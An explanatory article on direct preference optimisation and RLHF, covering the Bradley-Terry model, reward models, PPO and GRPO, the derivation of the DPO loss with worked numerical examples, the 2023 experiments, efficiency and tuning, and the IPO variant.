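# Direct preference optimisation and training on binary human feedback

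## How human comparisons become a training signal

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fits a language model to human preferences, using pairs of responses to the same prompt in which a person has marked the one they prefer. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed it as a simpler replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI had used to make InstructGPT, the predecessor of ChatGPT. In RLHF, developers first train a reward model, a separate network that scores responses to predict which ones people will choose, and then train the language model to produce responses that score well. DPO skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs. Instead of pairs, related methods use single responses that somebody has marked good or bad. Researchers have also applied both approaches to image generators.

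All of these methods take their assumptions, and most of their vocabulary, from RLHF, so the older method has to come first.

### Why people compare responses instead of writing them

Given a prompt x, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The probability of a whole response y is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over responses, usually written π(y | x) and called the policy, a term borrowed from reinforcement learning. The model generates a response by sampling from this distribution one token at a time, so the same prompt can give different responses. Training changes the distribution, making some responses more likely and others less likely.

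After pretraining on text, developers normally begin with supervised fine-tuning. People write good responses to a set of prompts, and training raises the probability of each demonstration. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes this step for InstructGPT, which used about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations from a team of about 40 contractors. The resulting model is already a usable assistant, and the later stages start from it.

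Its weakness is that it only rewards imitation. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), and pointed out that the objective does not distinguish an invented fact from a harmless choice of synonym. It also raises the probability of every demonstration, including the poor ones. Rafailov and colleagues give an example of the same problem. A model should know about a misconception that half the population holds, but it should not assert it in half of its answers.

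Demonstrations are also expensive. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, add that qualities such as tone or harmlessness rarely have one correct response for a model to copy. Comparing two candidates is often much easier than writing an ideal answer. In some tasks people cannot demonstrate the behaviour at all. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, worked with simulated robots and Atari games. A person may recognise a good backflip without being able to steer a many-jointed robot through one. Their contractors watched two clips of one to two seconds each and picked the better one, taking three to five seconds per judgement. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach the backflip. The researchers preferred comparisons to numerical scores because people found comparing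 easier "in some domains", a more modest claim than the one often repeated.

Each item of this data is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback on many language models. Asked who the president of South Africa is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised the user to check a recent source. The annotator chose the second answer. A preference dataset contains many such pairs, and Stiennon and colleagues released one with 64,832 comparisons of summaries.

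### From choices to scores

A list of choices is not yet something a model can maximise. Turning it into scores requires an assumption about how choices depend on quality, and nearly everyone in this field makes the same one, the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Suppose that every response y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y). The probability that a person chooses response 1 over response 2 is then

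$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. A score gap of 1 gives 0.73, a gap of 2 gives 0.88, and a gap of 4 gives 0.98. Chess players know the same formula as the Elo rating system, in which a gap of 2 on this scale corresponds to roughly 350 rating points.

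The formula uses only the difference between scores. Adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt changes no prediction, so comparisons can show that one response is better than another, but not that either is good. The size of the difference has to be estimated from how often people choose one response over the other. Most datasets have only one judgement per pair, so the estimate depends on what the model can generalise from similar pairs.

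The formula also implies that people almost never err when the gap is large. Christiano and colleagues thought their raters made mistakes at a steady rate however obvious the answer, so they assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random.

To build the reward model, developers usually take the supervised model, remove its final layer and put in its place an output that yields one number. They then minimise the loss

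$$L(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

in which y_w is the chosen response, y_l is the rejected one, and the average runs over the dataset. If the network scores the chosen response 2 points above the rejected one, the pair contributes a loss of 0.13. If it has them the wrong way round by the same amount, the loss is 2.13 and the correction to the scores is about seven times as strong. This is logistic regression with a very large network supplying the features. Because the zero point is arbitrary, Stiennon and colleagues shifted the finished scores so that the human-written summaries in their dataset averaged zero.

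The resulting predictions are only moderately accurate. Ouyang and colleagues split their contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of the contractors they had trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of the group left out with 69.6%. The contractors agreed with each other at a similar rate, 72.6%, so a good part of the remaining error probably reflects disagreement between people rather than a defect in the network.

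### Training the policy against the scores

With a reward model in hand, the obvious next step is to make the policy's responses score as high as possible. RLHF does this with a restraint. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big),$$

with the second term, like the first, averaged over prompts. Here π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy of the policy as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. The KL divergence (short for Kullback-Leibler) measures how far the policy has moved from that copy: it is the average, over responses that the policy itself generates, of log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x). It is zero when the two distributions are identical. The constant beta sets the price of moving away.

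The KL penalty is needed because the reward model is reliable only on responses like those it was trained on. OpenAI's *learning to summarize with human feedback*, a plain-language account of the Reddit work, describes what happens when a policy moves too far from them. The researchers trained policies with different KL penalties and had people judge the summaries. Optimising harder against the reward model improved the summaries at first and then made them worse. A summary printed to illustrate the effect, of a post by a 28-year-old asking whether it was too late to take up gymnastics, begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty is also meant to preserve variety, because without it a policy can collapse onto one type of high-scoring answer.

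The choice of beta matters a good deal. In three of their runs with the same starting model and reward model, lowering beta from 0.10 to 0.07 to 0.05 raised the final KL divergence from 3.8 to 9.4 to 19.0. A divergence of 19 means that a typical summary had become about 180 million times more probable than under the reference model. Spread over a summary of up to 48 tokens, that is a factor of about 1.5 per token.

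Ordinary gradient descent cannot maximise this objective directly, because the policy samples each response as a string of discrete tokens, and no gradient passes from the score back through the sampling. In reinforcement learning, the policy instead generates a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and the training program subtracts the KL penalty. The program then compares the result with the expected score, raises the probability of the tokens in responses that did better than expected, and lowers it for the rest. In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard algorithm in early RLHF, the expected score comes from another network, the value model or critic. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) also introduced a limit on each update, so that once a token's probability has changed by more than a set proportion (20% in InstructGPT), pushing it further in the same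 direction brings no gain. Training this way requires the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the critic, and OpenAI reported that it took about 320 GPU-days for its 6.7-billion-parameter summariser.

A later algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), removes the critic. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced it partly to save memory. The policy generates a group of responses to one prompt, and each response's advantage, the number that decides how strongly to reinforce it, is

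$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

If one response out of four scores 1 and the others score 0, the successful one gets an advantage of about 1.7 and the others about −0.6. When all four score the same, every advantage is zero and, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes, the group contributes only the KL term. GRPO keeps PPO's limit on each update and its penalty for leaving the reference model, according to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026). GRPO's scores need not come from human judgements. DeepSeek's R1 model, for example, became known for mathematical reasoning after training in which a program could check the answers.

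The two-stage method was cumbersome, but it worked. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors preferred the responses of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. In the Reddit experiments, people preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for summaries from a supervised model ten times its size. Some of that advantage came from length, since the labellers liked longer summaries and the trained models learned to write them.

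### Two kinds of binary feedback

The word "binary" causes confusion in this literature because it is used for two kinds of feedback. Rafailov and colleagues describe DPO's loss as a binary cross-entropy, where the two outcomes are that a person prefers the first response or the second. Feedback from a thumbs-up button under a chatbot's answer is also binary, but the person gives a single label to one response without comparing it to another.

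Preference pairs and single labels record different information, so neither can replace the other. When both responses to a prompt are bad, a preference pair still has a winner, and the data doesn't show that the winner was bad. When both are good, labelling each one separately records that they are good but not which is better. Pairs are also harder to collect because they require two responses to the same prompt, whereas a user can label whatever response is on the screen.

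InstructGPT's contractors gave feedback in both forms. They rated the quality of each response from 1 to 7 and answered yes/no questions about it, such as whether it failed to follow the instruction or gave harmful advice. Then they ranked all the responses to the prompt from best to worst. Ouyang and colleagues used the ratings and yes/no answers to evaluate models. They trained the reward model only on the rankings, which they split into pairs.

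Each ranking covered between four and nine responses, a format the researchers chose because it speeds up collection. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each ranking produced between 6 and 36 pairs, and the loss for a prompt was the average pairwise loss. These pairs are far from independent, because the eight comparisons between neighbours in a ranking of nine determine the other 28. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, since each response appeared in as many as eight separate updates. Keeping all the pairs from one prompt in the same update prevented this. The labelling interface encouraged contractors to mark responses of similar quality as tied, and the training procedure discarded the ties.

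Earlier projects had discarded information in much the same way. Stiennon and colleagues asked labellers to rate their confidence that one summary was better on a nine-point scale, but their loss function used only which summary the labeller preferred. Christiano and colleagues kept a little more by counting "equally good" as half a vote for each clip and dropping a pair only when the rater could not compare the two.

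Reducing human judgement to bare pairs was established practice before DPO, which kept this data format and the Bradley-Terry model but removed the separate reward network. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) groups DPO and its descendants as direct alignment algorithms because they take gradient steps on the preference data without an intermediate reward model. Researchers now disagree about whether it is best to train the policy directly on pairs, train it on single labels, go through a reward model, or use ranked lists without splitting them into pairs.

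## The case for training directly on pairs

In RLHF, reinforcement learning searches for the policy that does best under the reward model, after the KL penalty. Rafailov and colleagues argued that this search is unnecessary. An exact formula gives the best policy for any reward function, and it can be inverted to give, for any policy, a reward function under which that policy is best. Developers can therefore skip the reward network and adjust the language model itself until its corresponding reward function predicts people's choices. They don't need to run reinforcement learning afterwards, because the model they have trained is already the best policy for that reward function.

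### Deriving the loss

Take the RLHF objective for one prompt x, with any reward function r. The expected reward and the KL divergence are both averages over the policy's own responses, so they fit into a single average:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

Dividing by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation. Since r/β is the logarithm of e^(r/β), everything then goes under one logarithm:

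$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right].$$

This is nearly a KL divergence between the policy and the denominator. The only obstacle is that the denominator is not a probability distribution, because its values do not add up to 1 over all responses. Dividing by their sum Z(x), called the normalising constant or partition function, removes the obstacle:

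$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The quantity to minimise is now KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). The second term does not depend on the policy. The first is never negative and is zero only when π = π*, so π* is the unique optimum.

The best policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Rafailov and colleagues took this formula from earlier work, and it also appears in other fields. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives it a Bayesian reading in which the reference model is the prior, the reward divided by β is the log-likelihood, and π* is the posterior. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, connect it to models of human choice in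 which a person maximises reward minus a penalty for departing from a default policy.

The formula is impractical to use because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. Llama 3, a family of models from Meta, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so there are roughly 10^51 possible responses of just ten tokens. Nobody can calculate the sum, and even estimating it takes a lot of computation.

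Rafailov and colleagues got round this by solving the formula for the reward. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The constant is still there, but the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Since Z(x) depends on the prompt and not on the response, it appears in both rewards and cancels:

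$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\right).$$

The probability of a person's choice now depends only on the optimal policy and the reference model. The optimal policy is unknown, so DPO puts the model in training, π_θ, in its place and fits it to the recorded choices by maximum likelihood:

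$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad \hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

This is the reward-model loss from RLHF, with the implicit reward r̂ replacing the separate network's score for each response. The expression inside σ is the margin, which is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The same cancellation works for rankings of more than two responses under the Plackett-Luce model.

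Other researchers were looking for ways around reinforcement learning at about the same time, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes several of their methods. RRHF trains on ranked responses but still relies on a reward model to rank them. SLiC-HF penalises the model whenever the log-probability of the chosen response fails to exceed that of the rejected one by an amount that developers have to pick, and it adds a supervised term as a restraint. DPO's loss follows from the RLHF objective, so under ideal conditions minimising it gives the policy that RLHF is meant to find.

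### An example with three responses

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, with reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Their rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and beta is 1. The reference model therefore produces the best response least often.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Reference probability × e^reward | Optimal probability | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
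| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.18 | −1.03 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.29 | −0.03 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 1.478 | 0.53 | 0.97 |

The fourth column sums to Z = 2.793, and dividing each entry by Z gives the optimal probabilities. The optimal policy produces C much less than 100% of the time. A policy that always produced C would get a reward of 2 and a KL penalty of 1.61, for a net value of 0.39. The unchanged reference model does better, with a reward of 0.70 and no penalty. The optimal policy gets an average reward of 1.35 and a penalty of 0.32, for a net value of 1.03.

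The implicit rewards in the last column come from the probabilities alone. For C, log(0.53/0.2) is 0.97. Each implicit reward is lower than the original by 1.03, the logarithm of Z, but the gaps between neighbours are still exactly 1. The Bradley-Terry model therefore predicts that people will choose C over B 73% of the time with either set of rewards. B's implicit reward is just below zero because its probability fell slightly, from 0.30 to 0.29. B's original reward is higher than A's, but lower than the break-even reward of 1.03 at this value of beta.

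A smaller beta moves the optimum further from the reference model. At a beta of 0.5, the three probabilities become 0.04, 0.16 and 0.80. At a beta of 2, they are 0.325, 0.322 and 0.353. A is still slightly more probable than B, even though B has the higher reward, because A was much more probable under the reference model. The implicit reward measures how much a response's probability has risen relative to the reference model, not the probability itself.

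In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) base an objection on this point. They prove that a policy can lower the DPO loss while still giving the rejected response the higher probability, and conclude that DPO is equivalent to RLHF only if the reference model is good enough. The risk is real, but the identity behind DPO still holds, and the example suggests that the problem comes mainly from penalising departures from a poor reference model. With a beta of 2, the exact optimum of the RLHF objective also leaves A more probable than B, and Yang and colleagues accept that RLHF has this property.

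### Whether a policy can represent every reward function

A reward network can give any score to any response, whereas DPO's implicit rewards have to come from a set of probabilities that add up to 1. Rafailov and colleagues proved that, in principle, DPO can still represent any preferences between responses that a reward network can.

"Direct Preference Optimization" defines two reward functions as equivalent if, for each prompt, they differ by the same amount on every response. Under the Bradley-Terry model, equivalent functions predict the same choices. They also have the same optimal policy, because adding the same amount to every response's reward doesn't change how the responses compare. A method therefore only needs to be able to represent one function from each group of equivalent functions.

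The theorem is that every reward function r is equivalent to the implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref), of some policy π, provided that β is positive and the reference model gives every response a probability above zero. In the proof, subtracting β log Z(x) from r gives this implicit reward, the same step that turned the rewards 0, 1 and 2 into −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97. Each group of equivalent reward functions contains only one function of this form. If two policies had equivalent implicit rewards, one policy's probabilities for a prompt would all be the same multiple of the other's. Both sets add up to 1, so the multiple has to be 1 and the policies are the same.

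The argument assumes that the policy can represent any probability distribution over responses. This assumption is explicit in the paper's appendix, where the derivation is for "a general non-parametric policy class". A real language model has a fixed architecture and a finite number of parameters, and the equivalence can fail when no setting of those parameters reaches the optimum. This possibility is a large part of the case for a separate reward model. The theorem also covers only what a policy can represent, and does not guarantee that training on a limited set of pairs will find the right reward function.

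Rafailov and colleagues used the same algebra to explain why PPO is hard to stabilise. Subtracting β log Z(x) from the reward does not change the best policy, but it measures each response against a baseline for that prompt. Without a baseline, some prompts give high rewards and others low ones almost regardless of the response, which makes the gradient estimates very noisy. PPO's critic has to learn to approximate the baseline, which is difficult. Some earlier projects instead subtracted the score of a human-written response, which estimates the baseline from a single sample. DPO needs no baseline because it always compares two responses to the same prompt.

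### What one update does

The gradient of the loss shows how a pair changes the model. Writing r̂ for the implicit reward as before, it is

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

Training moves the parameters against the gradient, so the term with y_w raises the log-probability of the chosen response and the term with y_l lowers that of the rejected one. The factor σ(…) weights both terms by the probability that the model, read as a reward model, currently assigns to the choice the person did not make. If the model ranks the pair wrongly, with a margin of −2, the weight is 0.88. If it ranks the pair correctly, the weight is 0.12 at a margin of 2 and about 0.02 at a margin of 4, so pairs that the model already orders correctly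 by a wide margin have almost no further effect.

At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are the same, so every implicit reward is zero. Every pair therefore has a margin of 0, a loss of 0.693 (the logarithm of 2) and a weight of 0.5, however good or bad the responses are. Suppose the three-response model from the example has one adjustable number for each response, with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of these numbers. In its first pair, a person chose C over A. With a beta of 1 and a step size of 1, the update adds 0.5 to C's number and subtracts 0.5 from A's. The probabilities of A, B and C go from 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 to 0.33, 0.32 and 0.35. The margin is now 1, the loss is 0.313 and the weight is 0.27, so a second update on the same pair would be about half as large. B's probability rises slightly, although B isn't in the pair, only because the probabilities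 must add up to 1.

A language model uses the same parameters for all responses, so an update on one pair also changes the probabilities of many other responses. The update can even reduce the probability of the chosen response, which is one of several faults that later variants of the loss address.

The weight helps prevent training from degrading the model. Rafailov and colleagues tried a simpler method, unlikelihood training, which raises the log-probability of chosen responses and lowers that of rejected ones without weighting the pairs by how wrong the model is. A log-probability has no lower limit, so training can keep lowering it for rejected responses long after the model has learned the preference. On the Reddit summaries, this made the model produce nonsense. One printed sample is the word "girl" followed by a long run of "when".

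Beta appears twice in the gradient, inside the weight and as a multiplier in front. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, shows that at the first step the derivative of the loss with respect to the gap in log-probabilities is exactly −β/2. Halving beta therefore halves the first step as well as weakening the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Kruzhilov trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with plain gradient descent and a fixed learning rate, and found that the size of the initial gradient stayed proportional to beta to within about 2% over a twentyfold range. The divergence per token rose from 0.54 at a beta of 0.01 to 0.83 at 0.002, as the usual understanding of the KL penalty predicts, but at the smallest values of beta the model barely moved. Adaptive optimisers such as AdamW, which rescale each step, hide much of this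 effect unless beta is very small. The theoretical optimum is unchanged, but beta controls the KL divergence less directly than the derivation suggests.

### The 2023 experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, but only the simplest allowed a direct check of the theory. GPT-2-large received the first two to eight tokens of an IMDb film review and had to continue it in a positive tone. An existing sentiment classifier served as the true reward. The researchers generated four continuations for each of 25,000 openings and used the classifier to pick the more positive continuation in each of the six possible pairs, which gave about 150,000 preference pairs. Because they knew the true reward, they could measure both a policy's reward and its KL divergence from the reference model. Both matter because a slightly higher reward is not clearly an improvement if it requires a much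 larger divergence.

They made 22 training runs across the methods. For DPO they used betas of 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5, and for PPO they set target KL divergences of 3, 6, 9 and 12. Every 100 steps they measured the policy's average reward and divergence. DPO earned the highest reward at every level of divergence. The paper's most informative result is that DPO also beat a version of PPO that received the classifier's true scores instead of those of a learned reward model. Errors in a reward model cannot explain that version's deficit, so on this task the problem was the reinforcement learning itself. However, the task was very easy, with short texts, a small model and labels free of human disagreement.

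The second task was summarising Reddit posts, known as TL;DR, using human comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. DPO and PPO both started from the same supervised version of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. GPT-4 compared each model's summaries with the human-written ones in the test set. At a sampling temperature of 0, which gives the least random output, DPO's summaries won about 61% of these comparisons and PPO's won 57%, PPO's best result at any temperature. At high temperatures, PPO's win rate could fall to that of GPT-J before fine-tuning, while DPO's held up much better. DPO's highest win rate also exceeded that of best-of-N sampling, in which the supervised model writes N summaries and a reward model selects one. Rafailov and colleagues had hardly tuned beta for this task, so they thought the result might understate what DPO could do.

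In a direct comparison, 25 human volunteers preferred DPO's summary to PPO's in 58% of 272 judgements. The volunteers were students, recent graduates and visitors at Stanford, mostly in computer science. If the judgements were independent, the margin of error would be about six percentage points either way, but it is somewhat wider because two people judged most of the pairs. DPO's advantage is probably real, but it is modest.

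The same study also tested GPT-4 as a judge, with mixed results. GPT-4 chose DPO's summary 54% of the time when asked which was better and more concise, but 47% of the time when asked only which better covered the important points. Rafailov and colleagues used the first prompt for their main figures because its verdicts were closer to people's, who chose long, repetitive summaries less often than GPT-4 did. With that prompt, GPT-4 agreed with the volunteers on 67% of the DPO comparisons, about as often as the volunteers agreed with each other (65%).

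To test the models on unfamiliar material, the researchers had them summarise news articles from the CNN/DailyMail dataset with no further training. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the reference summaries 36% of the time, compared with 26% for PPO. At a slightly higher temperature, the figures were 31% and 23%. Both models lost to the reference summaries more often than not, but DPO did better than PPO, even though PPO had trained on additional unlabelled Reddit prompts. This was early evidence against the worry that a policy fitted directly to pairs would generalise worse than one trained through a reward model.

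The third task was dialogue, using 170,000 conversations that Anthropic had collected to train a helpful and harmless assistant. The researchers tried a publicly available PPO model trained on the same data, but found no prompt or temperature at which it did better than Pythia-2.8B, the pretrained model from which their DPO model started. They therefore used best-of-128 sampling as "a rough proxy for PPO-level performance". DPO did about as well as this baseline or better, without generating 128 responses to every question. It was also the only computationally practical method whose responses beat the ones people had preferred in the dataset. The result shows that DPO worked on dialogue, but not that it beat a competent PPO run.

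GPT-4 was again the judge, and in one of the printed examples it chose a wrong answer over a right one. Asked for 7 plus 2, the DPO model gave the right answer and then rambled about an invented "arithmetic-prefix method". The preferred response in the dataset was "11", which GPT-4 chose and called accurate.

No model in these experiments had more than 6 billion parameters, and Rafailov and colleagues left larger ones to future work. They also noticed a slight decline in performance late in the dialogue training and wondered whether it was a form of the over-optimisation seen in RLHF. Later comparisons have had mixed results. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that DPO performed better than PPO at Meta, while *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) reports that PPO surpassed DPO after tuning.

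### What the method saves

The case for DPO has always rested on efficiency as well as win rates. A method that only matched PPO's performance would still be attractive if it needed far fewer resources, and DPO's design directly reduces memory use and sampling.

PPO must hold all four of its models in memory, along with gradients and optimiser statistics for the two it trains, the policy and the critic. *Pretrain Value, Not Reward* (2025) measured PPO at 41.4 GB on each of eight GPUs, and an alternative with three models, only one of them in training, at 27.5 GB. DPO needs two models, the policy and the frozen reference.

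Developers can also remove the reference model from memory. Neither the model nor the dataset changes during training, so they can compute the model's log-probability for every response once, store the results and unload it. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of open models, describes this technique for DPO on a 70-billion-parameter model. The same team processed the chosen and rejected responses one after the other instead of together, which saved more memory. In *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF, Lambert estimates that storing the reference values cuts peak memory by about half.

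DPO saves time mostly by avoiding sampling. Throughout PPO training, the policy must generate new responses token by token. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) identifies this sequential generation as the step that dominates the running time. In DPO the responses already exist, and a model can compute the probabilities of all their tokens in parallel. A DPO training step is therefore much like a supervised fine-tuning step, except that it uses two responses and the stored reference values. The code for the loss is about four lines long.

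Part of this saving is only apparent, because somebody had to generate and label the responses beforehand. Rafailov and colleagues recommend sampling both responses in each pair from the reference model and then having people compare them. Developers avoid this work only when they reuse an existing dataset, whose responses usually come from some other model. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues advise fine-tuning on the chosen responses first and using the result as the reference model, so that it might at least plausibly produce the responses in the data, as they did in the dialogue experiment.

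According to Lambert, many groups outside the large companies were struggling to reproduce RLHF in 2023, and most open models described as aligned had only had supervised fine-tuning. DPO let teams experiment with preference data even if they could not run a reinforcement learning system. It was also useful to large companies, and Meta found that it took less computation than PPO on its biggest models.

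The claim that DPO needs little tuning has held up less well. Rafailov and colleagues reported their results "with almost no tuning of hyperparameters", meaning settings such as beta and the learning rate. Lambert recalls that people didn't find data and settings that made DPO work well until about the autumn of 2023. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) measured how much the settings matter by training Qwen3 models of five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on a grid of learning rates and betas. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the best and worst settings were about 295 Elo points apart, enough for the better model to win roughly 85% of comparisons. DPO's whole improvement over the supervised model was 176 points, and the worst settings left the model worse than it was before DPO.

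Good settings were also hard to predict. The loss on held-out pairs was a poor guide, and for the smallest model, the setting with the lowest loss did worst on the chat benchmarks. Settings that suited the two smallest models tended to rank badly on the three larger ones. When Mahadik and colleagues switched to a different preference dataset, the best setting from the original data was the worst of the nine they compared, for both the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models. They ran each setting only once, so chance may account for some of the differences. They also did not tune PPO for comparison, and PPO has more settings to get right, including those of the critic. DPO may still be easier to tune, but developers cannot safely copy its settings from someone else's model.

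Short trial runs reduce the compute needed to choose settings. After about 30% of training, the ranking of the settings correlated with the final ranking at between 0.63 and 0.90, depending on model size. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the setting that led at that stage was also the best at the end, while the setting that had worked best for the 1.7-billion-parameter model was the worst.

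## Faults of the pairwise loss and the variants that address them

Tuning cannot fix some weaknesses of DPO because they come from the loss itself. The loss depends only on the difference between two implicit rewards and always falls as that difference grows. Each implicit reward is a sum over tokens, which makes it sensitive to length. Researchers have proposed many variants of the loss, most of which change one of these features.

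### Overconfidence from single labels

Most datasets have only one label per pair, so every pair in them looks like a unanimous preference. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a unanimous preference requires an infinite gap in scores. The DPO loss for a pair therefore keeps falling as the margin grows, from 0.018 at a margin of 4 to 0.0003 at a margin of 8.

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, show that if one response always loses to another, DPO's optimal policy gives it a probability of zero at any value of beta, so raising beta to strengthen the KL penalty does not help. This can happen even when people disagree. If 80% of people would choose one response over the other, a single label still makes the preference look unanimous, and one time in five it favours the wrong response.

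Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues think RLHF is less exposed to this problem because reward models do not fit their labels perfectly. Developers also regularise the reward models, so the scores stay finite and the KL penalty still has an effect. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection.

To find a loss without the fault, they wrote down a more general objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \mu}\big[\Psi\big(P(y \succ y' \mid x)\big)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

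Here μ is the distribution that produced the responses in the data, P is the true proportion of people who prefer y to y′, and Ψ is any function that never decreases. If Ψ is the log-odds, log(P/(1 − P)), and the Bradley-Terry model holds, the optimal policy is the same as for RLHF and DPO. Log-odds have no upper limit and change fastest when P is near 0 or 1, so raising a win rate from 98% to 99% counts about as much as raising it from 50% to 67%.

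Identity preference optimisation (IPO) uses Ψ(P) = P instead. The objective is then the policy's win rate minus the KL penalty. A win rate cannot exceed 1, so the penalty always matters. The derivation does not need the Bradley-Terry model either, as the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) notes. In terms of DPO's implicit rewards, the loss is

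$$L_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)^2\Big].$$

Training moves the margin towards one half, and reduces it if it overshoots. The target is one half because the loss includes every pair in both orders. The recorded result is 1 in one order and 0 in the other, and the margin that minimises the sum of the two squared errors is halfway between them.

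Suppose a prompt has two responses, equally likely under the reference model, and everyone prefers the first. DPO's optimum gives the first response a probability of 1 whatever beta is. IPO's optimum gives it 0.62 at a beta of 1, 0.92 at a beta of 0.2 and 0.99 at a beta of 0.1.

The paper tests IPO only on toy problems like this one. In one of them, a policy over three responses trained for 18,000 steps on three pairs that ranked the responses from best to worst. DPO put all the probability on the best response at every beta, while IPO stayed close to the reference model when beta was large. Language models usually see each pair only a few times, and DPO's updates shrink as the margin grows, so real training runs normally stop well short of the theoretical optimum. The toy results show that the fault exists, but they don't measure how much damage it does in practice.

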